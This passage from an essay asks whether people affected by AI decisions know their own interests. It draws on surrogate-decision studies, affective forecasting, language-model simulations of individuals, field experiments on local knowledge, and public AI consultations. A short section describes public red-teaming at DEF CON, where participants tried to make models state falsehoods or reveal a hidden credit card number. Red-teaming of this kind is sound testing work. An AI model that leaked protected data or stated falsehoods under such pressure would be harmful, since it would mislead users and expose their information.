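The shoe argument depends on affected people knowing something about their own interests that experts can't easily learn. Inconsistent survey answers about AI risk cast some doubt on this, but researchers have nothing to check those answers against. Medicine offers a better test, because doctors often have to treat patients who can't speak for themselves, and researchers have measured how well other people can tell what those patients would want.

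### How well others can tell

If an unconscious patient has left no instructions, American doctors usually turn to a surrogate, normally a close relative, who judges what the patient would want. To find out how often surrogates are right, researchers describe an imaginary illness to a patient who can still answer. In one scenario, a man imagines that he has spent months in a coma after a stroke and breathes through a machine. He says whether he would want doctors to try to restart his heart if it stopped, and his wife separately predicts his answer.

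*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 studies of this kind, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted the patients' wishes correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and those who had discussed the patient's wishes with the patient did no better than those who hadn't. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews studies in which the imagined illnesses included brain disease and permanent confusion. The median agreement between patients and surrogates in those studies was 71%.

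Medical training doesn't seem to help people judge what patients want, since doctors did worse at this than relatives in several studies. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a project across several hospitals in which the orders in patients' records matched the care the patients had asked for only 30.2% of the time.

These results seem to support the shoe argument. If a wife of forty years gets one answer in three wrong, a panel of strangers is unlikely to do better by guessing. But a surrogate can score high while knowing little about the individual. Another study titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about treatments for a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and nothing, surrogates predicted correctly for 192 of the 200 patients. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so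 a stranger who guessed "yes" every time would have been right more often than the surrogates.

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) tested a similar guess on many scenarios. Their rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right 78.5% of the time, and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time in the same scenarios. So a panel with good statistics might predict most people's choices as well as their families can. It would still be wrong about every patient with unusual wishes, such as a man who wants to be kept alive in a permanent coma.

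*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' wishes about end-of-life care stayed the same, but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. A wife who remembers exactly what her husband wanted last year could therefore be wrong today. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that a surrogate may also understand a partner's wishes and still choose differently because one of them is more cautious.

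All these studies count the patient's answer as correct. They show that other people often can't predict what a patient will choose, but they don't show whether her choice is good for her.

### Predicting one's own feelings

The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert have spent decades studying affective forecasting, or predicting how one will feel. For a 1998 paper, they and their colleagues asked assistant professors to predict how happy they would be in the first few years after getting or failing to get tenure, a permanent post. On a seven-point scale, the professors expected a difference of about 2.5 points. Among people who had been through the decision in the previous five years, those who got tenure and those who didn't differed in happiness by about half a point, which could have been due to chance.

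People tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them, an error Wilson and Gilbert call the impact bias. One reason is that they picture the event and forget everything else that will fill their days. Football fans made more moderate predictions of how the result of a big game would affect them when researchers first had them write down what else they would be doing afterward. People also underestimate how well they come to terms with bad news.

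Some of the error may come from how the questions were worded. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that participants often predicted how they would feel about an event but later reported how they felt in general. A man who has lost his job may enjoy his dinner and still be miserable about the job. When both questions clearly concerned the event, people predicted much better. Wilson and Gilbert disputed this reanalysis, so the size of the impact bias is uncertain.

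In another of Gilbert's experiments, from 2009, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute date with a man. Some saw his photograph and profile. Others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him, and their errors were about half as large. Yet most of the women believed the profile would be the better guide. A stranger who has had an experience can therefore know more about how I will react to it than I do. This supports having a panel ask people with experience, but not the idea that everyone is the best judge of their own future.

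### Illness from the inside and the outside

Health economists ask people to rate states of health on a scale where 0 is as bad as being dead and 1 is full health. A common method is to ask how many years of healthy life would be as good as ten years with an illness. Someone who answers six rates the illness at 0.6.

In a 1978 Canadian study, David Sackett and George Torrance found that the general public rated life on dialysis at 0.39, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health), while dialysis patients rated it at 0.56. The difference affects which treatments a health service buys. A programme that keeps 100 patients alive on dialysis for ten years is worth 390 healthy years by the public's ratings and 560 by the patients'.

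Dialysis patients seem to know something about life on dialysis that the public doesn't. In 2005 Jason Riis and colleagues used handheld computers to ask 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar age and background about their mood several times a day for a week. The two groups' moods were about the same, though the healthy people had expected life on dialysis to be much worse. A panel of healthy experts would probably have made the same mistake. This is the best evidence in this literature for the shoe argument, because the patients learned what dialysis is like by living with it.

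It also counts against putting such questions to a general vote, since most voters are healthy and share the experts' ignorance. Before a new AI system comes into use, nearly everyone is in the same position as the healthy public. The patients also misunderstood part of their own situation. Those in Riis's study thought they would have been considerably happier had they never fallen ill, but the healthy people weren't much happier than they were.

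People do not adapt to everything. Richard Lucas followed Germans and Britons through yearly surveys and found in 2007 that those who became disabled reported a fall in life satisfaction, with little later recovery. People may also misjudge an experience once it is over. Dylan Smith and colleagues studied people who had lived with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen that drains waste into a bag, until surgeons reversed it. These former patients rated life with a colostomy about as low as people who had never had one, and well below current patients. The ratings can't show whether former patients had forgotten what it was like or current patients were making their lives sound better than they were.

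### Wants that shrink to fit

If current patients are making the best of a bad situation, their contentment is weak evidence that the situation is good. The political theorist Jon Elster called this general problem adaptive preference in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In his account, an adaptive preference is a want that has shrunk to fit the available options without the person noticing. He distinguished this from deliberately learning to want less, which a person can do freely. Two people can therefore give the same modest survey answer even though only one has an adaptive preference.

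The economist Amartya Sen often cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Sen had no reason to think the widows were healthier. He concluded that they had learned to expect so little that they didn't think their poor health was worth reporting.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for years. Men there could move on to better-paid work and women couldn't, but Jayamma accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum argues that governments shouldn't treat such acceptance as proof that nothing is wrong. She proposes ten capabilities, including bodily health and some control over one's surroundings, that everyone should have even if they don't currently say they want them.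 People would remain free not to use them.

But an outsider who is allowed to set aside what people say can easily become the kind of ruler that the shoe argument warns against. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has objected that others dismiss disabled people's reports of good lives as adaptive preferences simply because they assume that disability is bad. Nobody could disprove a diagnosis made this way, since the happier a person says she is, the more she is assumed to have adapted.

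The philosopher Serene Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that a choice which looks like adaptation is often the best option available. A woman who gives her husband and sons most of the food may know that she is hungry but need their protection. Khader reserves the term "adaptive preference" for preferences that harm a person's basic well-being, that formed in bad conditions, and that the person would probably give up in better ones. She wants aid workers to ask people for their reasons and work out improvements with them, without assuming that they can't think for themselves.

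A panel could treat contentment with an AI system in the same way. If a warehouse worker says she doesn't mind software that times her toilet breaks, the panel shouldn't overrule her, but it could ask people who have moved to a warehouse without the software whether they would go back. The panel should also consider whether its own members have adapted, since researchers who have worked with a danger for years may have grown used to it too.

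### Language models as stand-ins

Experts who find it too slow to ask people about their interests might consult simulated people instead. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) describes simulated adults with different skills evaluating Canada's national AI strategy. If such simulations were accurate, an expert panel could learn the public's risk tolerance without asking anyone, much as Brennan's simulated oracle would calculate what voters want.

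The most encouraging results come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024; revised late 2026). An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and they also filled in surveys. A language model then predicted each person's answers to other questions from a long-running social survey. It was right 60.4% of the time when given only facts such as age, sex and party, barely better than always guessing the most common answer (59.3%). It was right 72.8% of the time when given the interview and surveys. When participants answered the questions again two weeks later, they matched their earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The interview and surveys therefore brought the model about two thirds of the way from 59.3% to the participants' own 79.5%.

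The extra information didn't help the simulations in games where participants divided real money or decided whether to trust a stranger. The simulations still behaved more like textbook rational players than the people did. This is a serious gap for a panel on AI, because one of the things it most needs to learn from the public is who should gain at whose expense.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found much weaker results on unfamiliar questions. They built simulations of individual Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their "twins" 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes. The correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged only 0.20. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins estimated the public's average answer about as well as a sample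 of ten people, which a panel could easily survey instead.

The twins' errors were also systematic. Their answers were more favourable to hiring by algorithm than the real people's answers, and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. They matched richer and better-educated people more closely than others. A panel that used the twins to decide how much AI risk to allow would therefore get answers biased towards technology and towards the people most like its own members. Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1, an older model, but the several newer models they tried did little better.

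Simulations seem to predict typical preferences better than individual ones. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed about 3,000 Americans pairs of invented life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agreed with a given person 66% to 68% of the time, and people agreed with their own earlier choices 74% of the time. The model did well largely because it usually picked the life that most people preferred, and Abdel Haq and colleagues don't claim that the model can reveal what a particular individual wants.

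They also compared how much income people and the model would trade for a longer life, which is close to the tradeoff Jones's stopping rule requires. Their published coefficients imply that GPT-5.4 valued longevity about 45% more than people did when it answered at once, a difference that could be due to chance, and about 127% more when it reasoned first. In Jones's main example, people who value a year of life at six times their consumption should refuse any extinction risk above 1.7% a year. If a panel raised that multiple to match the model's valuations, the limit would fall to about 1.1% using the immediate answers and about 0.7% using the reasoned ones.

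Computer predictions of patients' medical choices are about as accurate as relatives' predictions. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 Swiss people and conventional machine learning rather than a language model. Its model predicted whether someone would want resuscitation with up to 70.6% accuracy, better than the person's partner. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues had GPT-4 predict choices between two cancer treatments. It was right 70.5% of the time after seeing 28 of a patient's other choices, but only 53% after seeing five, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers generated the 50 synthetic patients in the study from real patients' answers.

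GPT-4 needed those earlier choices because the knowledge had to come from the patient. Marchegiani (2026) makes this point in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* against models that imitate a patient from her messages and other digital records. If the records show what she wanted, doctors can read them directly. If they don't, the model produces a plausible answer that reflects what similar people want. The argument is a little too quick, since a model might find a pattern across thousands of messages that no doctor has time to read. But it fully applies to a new AI danger that nobody's records mention.

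An accurate prediction of what a patient would want does not settle who should decide. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient liked the idea of tools that make such predictions, but a common view was that surrogates should decide how to use them.

### Harms that people have and haven't lived through

These studies suggest that people know their present lives fairly well. Dialysis patients know what their days are like, and neither healthy experts nor healthy voters do. Some AI harms are similar enough to familiar ones for this knowledge to be useful. Lucas and colleagues followed more than 24,000 Germans over 15 years and found that people who lost their jobs were, on average, less satisfied with life than before, even after they found new ones. A panel considering a system that would replace translators should therefore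 talk to people who have already lost such work, because translators who still have jobs may misjudge how the loss would feel, and so may the engineers.

Nobody has that kind of knowledge about human extinction. But the impact bias is no reason to dismiss people's fear of it, because people with this bias underestimate how well they will recover, and nobody would survive extinction to recover from it. The bias is a better reason to doubt forecasts of AI's benefits. Someone who imagines being 55 times richer or living for 1,400 years may well overestimate how much happier she would be. If so, she would accept more risk than is good for her, and an expert imagining the same future could make the same error.

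People who haven't lived through a catastrophe can still know what they care about now, such as their children's safety or having a say in how they live. The studies show that others have trouble identifying these concerns in an individual case and that people don't always report their own consistently. They don't show that AI experts can identify them better.

A loss of control over AI that people survived would be harder to judge. Their grandchildren might adapt to living under systems that nobody could switch off, and tell a survey that they were content. Fuerstein finds in Dewey the test of whether people remain satisfied with a policy when they reflect on its results, and by that test the outcome might count as a success. Many people alive today would call it a disaster, and better forecasts of the grandchildren's feelings wouldn't settle whether they or the grandchildren were right.

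## Field experiments and case studies of local knowledge

People may know their own lives well without that knowledge improving public decisions. Several researchers have studied what happens when officials consider or exclude local knowledge in real decisions. None of the decisions concerned AI, but the studies show whether such knowledge affects outcomes when money is at stake, and whether people need power for it to do so.

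### Choosing who is poor

The closest test of expert judgment against local judgment comes from Indonesia. In 2008 and 2009 the government gave about $3, a little over a day's wage, to the poorest households in 640 neighbourhoods. A lottery decided how officials would find those households (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, *Targeting the Poor*, 2012).

In a third of the neighbourhoods, officials went door to door and recorded 49 facts about each household, such as the type of roof and whether anyone owned a motorbike. They used a statistical formula to predict each household's consumption per person from these facts, and the households with the lowest predictions got the money. In another third, residents met and ranked all the households by how well off they were. A facilitator hung up a string, asked which of two households was better off, and attached name cards along the string until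 every household had a place. The last third used a hybrid method, in which residents ranked the households and officials then applied the formula to those ranked poorest.

Surveyors had already measured what a sample of households consumed. By that measure, the formula put 30% of households on the wrong side of the poverty line and the residents about 33%, or 16 mistakes against 18 in an average neighbourhood of 54 households. The gap was statistically weak, and most of it came from households near the line. Residents identified the very poorest about as well as the formula did. They also seem to have grown tired, since they made fewer mistakes with the households they ranked earliest.

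Even so, people preferred the residents' method. About 94% of neighbourhood heads called it appropriate, compared with 57% for the formula, and the residents' method drew about 60% fewer complaints in comment boxes.

The formula's designers built it to predict consumption per person, and the researchers scored both methods on that measure. The residents seem to have had a different idea of poverty. Among households that consumed the same amount, they ranked widows as poorer and relatives of local leaders as richer. Suppose a widow lives on $2.10 a day and her neighbour, whose brother is a local leader, lives on $1.90. If the poverty line is $2, paying her instead of him counts as two mistakes. But the residents may know that his brother would pay to replace his roof after a storm, and that nobody would pay to replace hers.

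Alatas and colleagues considered whether favouritism or ignorance could explain the residents' rankings. Favouritism doesn't fit, because leaders and their relatives were less likely to get money when residents did the ranking. Ignorance doesn't fit well either, because residents' opinions of their neighbours helped to predict consumption even after the researchers controlled for everything in the formula. An expert method can therefore do better by its own standard while people disagree about that standard, and a more accurate survey of consumption wouldn't settle whether the widow is poor.

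The government still had reasons to prefer its own measure. A ranking of who is poorest within a neighbourhood can't show which neighbourhoods are poorer. The researchers had fixed the number of recipients in each place in advance, which hid this weakness. They calculate that without this restriction, the formula would have beaten the residents by about 6 percentage points.

The experiment mainly tests, and supports, premise 2 of the shoe argument, that affected people hold relevant facts that experts lack. Residents were judging their neighbours, whereas the shoe argument concerns people's knowledge of their own lives. But when the researchers asked people to place themselves on a ladder from poorest to richest, the residents' rankings matched those answers better than the formula did (a correlation of about 0.45, compared with 0.34).

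The hybrid method also tests, on a small scale, asking people and then deciding. It was no more accurate than the residents alone and cost more than either of the other methods. Neighbourhood heads preferred it to the formula, but ordinary residents were no more satisfied with it. Another combination might work better, and the researchers suggest applying the formula first and then letting residents add very poor households it missed.

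### Women at the head of village councils

Premise 3 is that decision-makers use affected people's knowledge reliably only if those people have power. In *Women as Policy Makers*, Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004) found an unusually good test of this premise in India, where a constitutional amendment reserved a third of village council headships for women. Officials listed the councils by an old serial number and reserved every third one, so the selection was effectively random. The researchers compared 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan, each responsible for about 10,000 people.

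They used the formal requests that women and men had made to the councils as a guide to what each group wanted. In both West Bengal and Rajasthan, councils reserved for women moved spending towards what local women had asked for. In West Bengal, 31% of women's complaints were about drinking water, compared with 17% of men's, according to a summary by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action. Women there also complained more than men about roads. The reserved councils invested more in both, including an average of nine more drinking water facilities. In Rajasthan, women complained more than men about water but less about roads, and the reserved councils invested more in water and less in roads.

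Women could already vote in the other councils, attend public meetings twice a year and bring requests to the head's office, so the heads of those councils, nearly all men, could easily have found out what women wanted. Yet spending followed women's requests more closely when a woman headed the council, as we would expect if premise 3 is true. This suggests that giving a hospital nurse a seat on an AI panel might do more than surveying nurses every year.

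The male heads may have listened carefully and given other requests priority. That would still support premise 3, which is about whether decision-makers use what they hear. But the study doesn't show that water was a better use of the money than roads, and men in Rajasthan who wanted roads got fewer of them. Chattopadhyay and Duflo found no sign that the women's inexperience or poorer backgrounds explained the result. Later research has not settled how widely the result holds.

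### Voting for the same road

If leaders ignore what ordinary people know, giving everyone a vote should change what a village chooses. Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, tested this in 49 Indonesian villages that were choosing building projects to propose for funding. Each village chose one general project and one project that only women decided on, from options drawn up at smaller hamlet meetings. A lottery assigned some villages to decide at meetings and the others to hold a vote open to everyone. The meetings drew about 48 people from an average village population of 2,200, while the votes drew about 800 people per village, or 79% of those eligible.

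Voting hardly changed the choice of general project. Of the villages that voted, 59% chose a road or bridge, compared with 61% of those that held meetings. Voting moved the women's project to poorer hamlets, but it also brought the type of project closer to what village leaders preferred. Olken suggests that leaders had dominated the earlier meetings in the poorer hamlets. If so, poor women could choose from the list of projects but had little control over what was on it. Any AI panel's questionnaire would have the same framing problem.

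Voting made people much happier with the result. The share who said the project matched their wishes rose by 21 percentage points, and the share who expected to benefit from it rose by 18. Most of the increase remained when Olken compared people whose villages had chosen similar projects in similar places. Satisfaction with the women's project rose only among women, who were the only people to vote on it.

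This is good evidence that people value taking part, but it gives premise 3 little support. With only 49 villages, Olken could have missed moderate changes in the projects, but a large gap between what the meetings chose and what people wanted should have been visible. The result also shows that satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a decision serves people's interests, including in the experiment on poverty. An AI company could let its users vote on a list of products it already planned to release, and they might like the products more without having influenced anything.

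### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

In May 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from the damaged Chernobyl reactor onto the hills of Cumbria in northern England. For *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed sheep farmers there about the aftermath. Scientists first said the fallout would have no effect. On June 20 the government banned the sale and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, and scientists expected the ban to last three weeks.

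That figure had a sensible basis. Lambs excrete half their caesium about every 12 days, according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, so after three weeks a lamb should have about 30% of the original amount left. But that estimate holds only if the lamb stops eating caesium. The scientists relied on research into clay soils, which bind caesium so that grass can't absorb it. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays available to roots, so the lambs kept taking in more. The government extended the ban indefinitely, and the last restrictions on British farms ended in 2012.

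Wynne traces the soil error to the scientists' own model, and there is no reason to think that the farmers knew how caesium behaves in peat. But the farmers did know about sheep, land and grazing, and the scientists ignored that knowledge. In one experiment, the scientists spread a mineral that binds caesium on hillside plots and fenced sheep in on them. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition behind fences and ruin the results. The scientists went ahead, and later abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given. The farmers also knew that they couldn't keep whole flocks on the cleaner valley grass, because there wasn't enough of it.

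Scientists confidently told the farmers to keep their lambs until the contamination fell, and some who waited missed the deadline for compensation. Many farmers came to believe that the scientists were conspiring with a government that wanted to ruin hill farming. Their suspicion was understandable, because they lived near the Sellafield nuclear site, whose managers had kept much about a serious fire in 1957 secret. But an honest mistake about soil explains the failed forecast better than a plot does. The farmers were much better placed to judge how sheep would behave than what officials intended, and a panel hearing similar evidence about AI should distinguish people's knowledge of their own work from their beliefs about officials' motives.

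Wynne thinks the scientists lost trust mainly by sounding certain and not admitting their mistake. *The science of the lambs* quotes a farmers' union representative as saying, "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

Officials seem to have made a similar mistake when foot and mouth disease reached Cumbria in 2001. In *The Health and Social Consequences of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic*, someone who worked in farming recalls officials searching by helicopter for half a million missing sheep. They were searching in May, during lambing, but using June figures from two years earlier, when far more lambs would have been in the fields. Another interviewee says the army did look for people with local knowledge when it took over.

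These cases support premise 2, and they show that affected people can improve technical work as well as report what they want. They support premise 3 less strongly. The farmers had no power and the scientists ignored them, but more modest scientists might have listened without being forced to.

### AIDS patients and drug trials

American AIDS patients had more success in getting scientists to listen, as the sociologist Steven Epstein describes in *Impure Science* (1996). In the 1980s the disease killed most people who developed it. Researchers tested early drugs by giving some patients the drug and others an inactive pill, without telling anyone which they had. Some patients, fearing they would die if they got the inactive pill, had their pills analysed by a chemist or secretly took medicines that the trial prohibited. Others shared pills so that everyone would get at least some of the drug.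 If all the patients in a trial did that, both groups would receive half doses, and the trial would find no difference between them even if the drug worked.

The patients knew about this behaviour, but the trial designers often didn't. Activists, many of them in the protest group ACT UP, argued that trials should let participants take other treatments they needed and should admit the kinds of people who would later use the drug. Some statisticians agreed, because patients are more likely to follow rules they find acceptable. By the early 1990s activists had seats on committees of the government's AIDS trials network. They also helped persuade regulators to give some patients outside the trials early access to promising drugs. The case for early access rested partly on risk tolerance, since someone with a year to live may reasonably take an untested drug that a healthy person should refuse.

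The case fits premise 3 because the activists could make scientists pay attention. They staged large protests, and the researchers couldn't run a trial without willing patients. People exposed to a dangerous AI system usually have nothing similar to withhold. For example, a company doesn't need hospital patients' cooperation to release a model that could help someone attack their hospital.

The activists weren't always right about the science. Many wanted regulators to approve drugs that improved patients' immune cell counts, without waiting for survival data. In 1993 a large British and French trial called Concorde found that giving the drug AZT early raised those counts but did not help patients live longer. Patients were entitled to say how much uncertainty they would accept, but only a trial could show whether cell counts predicted survival.

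### Experts without certificates

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans objected to a common reading of both cases. They argued that the Cumbrian farmers were experts on hill sheep rather than laypeople, though they had learned from experience and had no certificates. Collins and Evans thought the phrase "lay expertise" made little sense, since someone with expertise in a subject isn't a layperson in it.

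Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished contributory expertise, which is enough skill to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough command of its language to talk seriously with the people who do it. The Cumbrian farmers had contributory expertise about sheep but couldn't get government scientists to take it seriously. Leading AIDS activists, unlike most people with AIDS, spent years studying trial reports and attending conferences until they could argue with researchers in technical terms.

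This weakens both cases as evidence for the shoe argument, because being affected by a decision is different from knowing something useful about it. Suppose an accountant in Manchester had inherited a Cumbrian farm the day before the fallout arrived. He would have stood to lose as much as his neighbours, but he couldn't have told the scientists that penned sheep lose condition. A shepherd he employed could have, even if she planned to leave the next month and so had little at stake. A panel that needs technical advice should consult the shepherd rather than the accountant, for the same reason it consults a soil chemist. That would still be expert rule, with a wider range of people counted as experts.

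But Collins and Evans applied this only to the technical part of a decision. They thought everyone with a stake has political rights, whatever they know. The accountant could still object to losing his farm to slightly lower the cancer risk for people who eat lamb, and the soil chemist would have no special authority to overrule him. The Indian study is also harder to reinterpret in their terms, because the women's requests for water mostly expressed what they needed.

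Wynne replied in 2003 that Collins and Evans took for granted that experts had already defined the problem correctly. The scientists in Cumbria treated the fallout as a question of how much caesium was in the meat. The farmers were also concerned with whether their way of life would survive and whether they could rely on institutions that had misled them before. Experience with sheep doesn't make someone an expert on those questions, but a panel that never heard from the farmers might not think to raise them. Collins and Evans are right about why the farmers' advice was good, but some reasons to listen to the farmers don't depend on their skill.

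### Which AI decisions are similar

The village decisions were local and recurring, and people soon saw the results. A village that picked the wrong road could propose another the next year, and a widow whom the ranking had left out could complain within days. These conditions make it easier to find out when local people are right and reduce the harm from their mistakes.

Decisions about using AI in a welfare office or a workplace are often similar. A government could almost repeat the Indonesian experiment by having an AI system choose which benefit claims to investigate in some offices and caseworkers choose in others. It should also ask claimants beforehand what they would count as a wrong decision, since the system's developers might count only missed fraud. Amsterdam's welfare pilot produced useful evidence within months, and the city could drop the system when it didn't work.

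German law already gives employees some power over software that can monitor them. An employer generally needs the agreement of the elected works council to introduce it, and an arbitration board decides if the two sides can't agree. Since 2021 it has also been easier for the council to bring in an outside expert, at the employer's expense, when it has to assess an AI system. Warehouse workers can therefore combine what they know about their shifts with technical advice, and they have enough power to make the employer listen.

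The Indonesian results might not fully carry over even here. Villagers knew the households they were ranking, whereas welfare claimants in a large city mostly don't know one another. Also, only $3 per household was at stake. Alatas and colleagues warn that people might learn to manipulate the rankings over time, and a company bidding for a large government contract would have much more reason to try.

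Releasing a model that can carry out cyberattacks is less like the village decisions. Hospital staff, like the pharmacist in the remote town, know what an attack would hit, and a panel needs that knowledge to estimate the damage. But if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can keep a copy, so the developer can't undo the release if the estimate is wrong.

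Deciding whether to continue a training run that might produce an uncontrollable system is very unlike the village decisions. Researchers can't try it in 640 places and count the errors, and people outside the company have nothing like the farmers' years of experience on the hills. The Cumbrian case does give a reason to doubt experts, because scientists there confidently applied findings from one kind of soil to another. AI researchers do something similar when they use tests on today's models to predict how much more capable ones will behave. But other scientists were better placed than the farmers to catch the soil error, and other AI researchers are probably better placed than the public to catch this one.

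A decision about nuclear waste shows that local people can also deal with dangers that give no quick feedback. Landström and Kemp studied a three-year partnership in West Cumbria that considered whether the area should join the search for an underground site to store radioactive waste, which stays dangerous for many thousands of years. They conclude that the process, which lay members led, changed both the science and the public. In January 2013 the county council voted to withdraw, although the borough around Sellafield had voted to continue, so the outcome depended on which group of affected people had the final say. The government had promised that communities could refuse, and it could look for a site elsewhere. A town can't opt out of the risk that someone loses control of an advanced AI system in the same way.

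## Attempts to give the public a say over AI risk

In November 2026 a television interviewer asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had elected him and Sam Altman. He replied "No one" and said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making such decisions, according to Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026). Companies and governments have consulted the public about AI many times since 2023. But they have mostly asked how chatbots should behave rather than how much danger people would accept, and they have nearly always kept the final say.

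### Asking people how a model should behave

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023 it ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI to find out what the public would put in one. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that designs ways for large groups to make decisions about technology. About 1,000 American adults proposed rules online and voted on each other's proposals, casting 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements.

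The organisers kept the statements that people with differing opinions supported, merged the duplicates and reworded the rest to suit the training method. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution matched Anthropic's own. Anthropic then trained a research model on the public's version. The model did about as well as the standard model on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and showed less social bias.

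Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) report in *Democratic AI is Possible* that Anthropic also used one of the public's principles to train a model it released. The principle is that Claude should be understanding and flexible towards people with disabilities. This slightly supports the idea that affected people know things that experts leave out, although Anthropic chose which principle to use.

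In her August 2026 magazine essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore criticizes what followed, noting that a small team at Anthropic wrote Claude's new constitution of January 2026 with advice from a few outside experts and the model itself. In 2025 Anthropic had also used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about their uses of AI and hopes for it. The sample was huge but included only Claude users, and a patient whose hospital loses its records in a cyberattack may never have used Claude.

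OpenAI and Meta have run similar exercises. OpenAI paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of collecting public opinion. Landemore, who advised that programme, thinks it led to far less than OpenAI's reach would allow. In 2025 OpenAI also asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge sample answers, and changed some of the rules for its models as a result. Meta held two forums on generative AI, in 2023 and 2024. In each, more than 1,000 people from several countries discussed questions such as how long a chatbot should keep their data.

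Since 2024, the Collective Intelligence Project has run the Global Dialogues, regular online rounds in which roughly 1,000 people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI and respond to each other's answers. The project does not run them for a single company. It publishes the results, and developers and governments can choose whether to use them.

### Inviting the public to break the models

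In public red-teaming, members of the public try to make an AI system misbehave so that its makers can fix it. Companies usually hire specialists for this, but in August 2023 more than 2,200 people at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas took turns attacking eight companies' language models. Each person had 50 minutes and a list of challenges, such as getting a model to state something false (one student got a model to say that nine plus ten is 21) or reveal a hidden credit card number.

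In late 2024 a Singapore government agency and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised an exercise in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries tested AI models for stereotypes about their own societies, in English and in their own languages. An engineer in California would probably not recognise an insult about a particular caste or province, let alone think to test for it.

Red-teaming therefore collects knowledge of where a harm is felt and turns it into evidence that engineers can check. It reveals little about how much a harm matters. A participant can show that a model gives dangerous advice in Tamil, but the organisers don't ask her whether the company should delay the model until the problem is fixed. They also choose the challenges, and at DEF CON nobody could submit the finding that a product shouldn't exist.

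### Forums drawn by lot

In ordinary surveys, people answer before they have thought about the question, a weakness that a forum drawn by lot can avoid. In 2024 Taiwan's government used such a forum to decide what to do about fraudulent investment advertisements that showed AI-generated copies of famous people. It sent 200,000 text messages at random and chose 447 people who together resembled the population. They met online in 44 groups of about ten. Tang, the digital minister at the time, explains that each group could pass on only ideas that all its members could accept. A few months later the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that made platforms verify who was paying for advertisements.

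The rule that a table could pass on only proposals everyone could live with probably helped the government find measures that would last. It also gave small minorities a lot of power to block proposals. If one person in five firmly objects to a proposal and nobody changes their mind, a random table of ten has only about an 11% chance of containing no objector. On average, fewer than five of the 44 tables would pass the proposal on. Tang says that the most drastic ideas never left the tables, and she counts this as an advantage. It may be one for advertising rules, but if the question were whether to stop a training run, both stopping and continuing might seem drastic to somebody.

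In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Alice Siu (2025) objects that a few people privately set the rules for how AI systems behave. She helps run Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which held a forum on AI agents in late 2025 with companies including Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal. Several hundred people in the United States and India read briefing material, talked in small groups and questioned experts. They considered questions such as when an agent should check with its user before acting. The companies kept control of their products. The lab's online platform has also hosted recent citizen forums on AI governance in Taiwan, according to The Loop's *Rethinking global governance with AI and deliberation*.

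### How much authority the public received

Ovadya and colleagues devised the Democracy Levels, a scale that grades how much power an organisation has handed to a public process. They borrowed the idea from the levels used for self-driving cars, where control passes in stages from driver to machine. In the table, "the authority" is whoever could otherwise decide alone, such as a company or a regulator.

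| Level | What the public process does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, because the authority decides alone |
| L1 | Gives advice when the authority asks for it |
| L2 | Writes a complete decision, which takes effect unless the authority vetoes or amends it under rules fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Makes a decision that the authority can't veto, provided it is feasible and answers the question set |
| L4 | Makes such decisions automatically whenever a stated condition occurs |
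| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes run |

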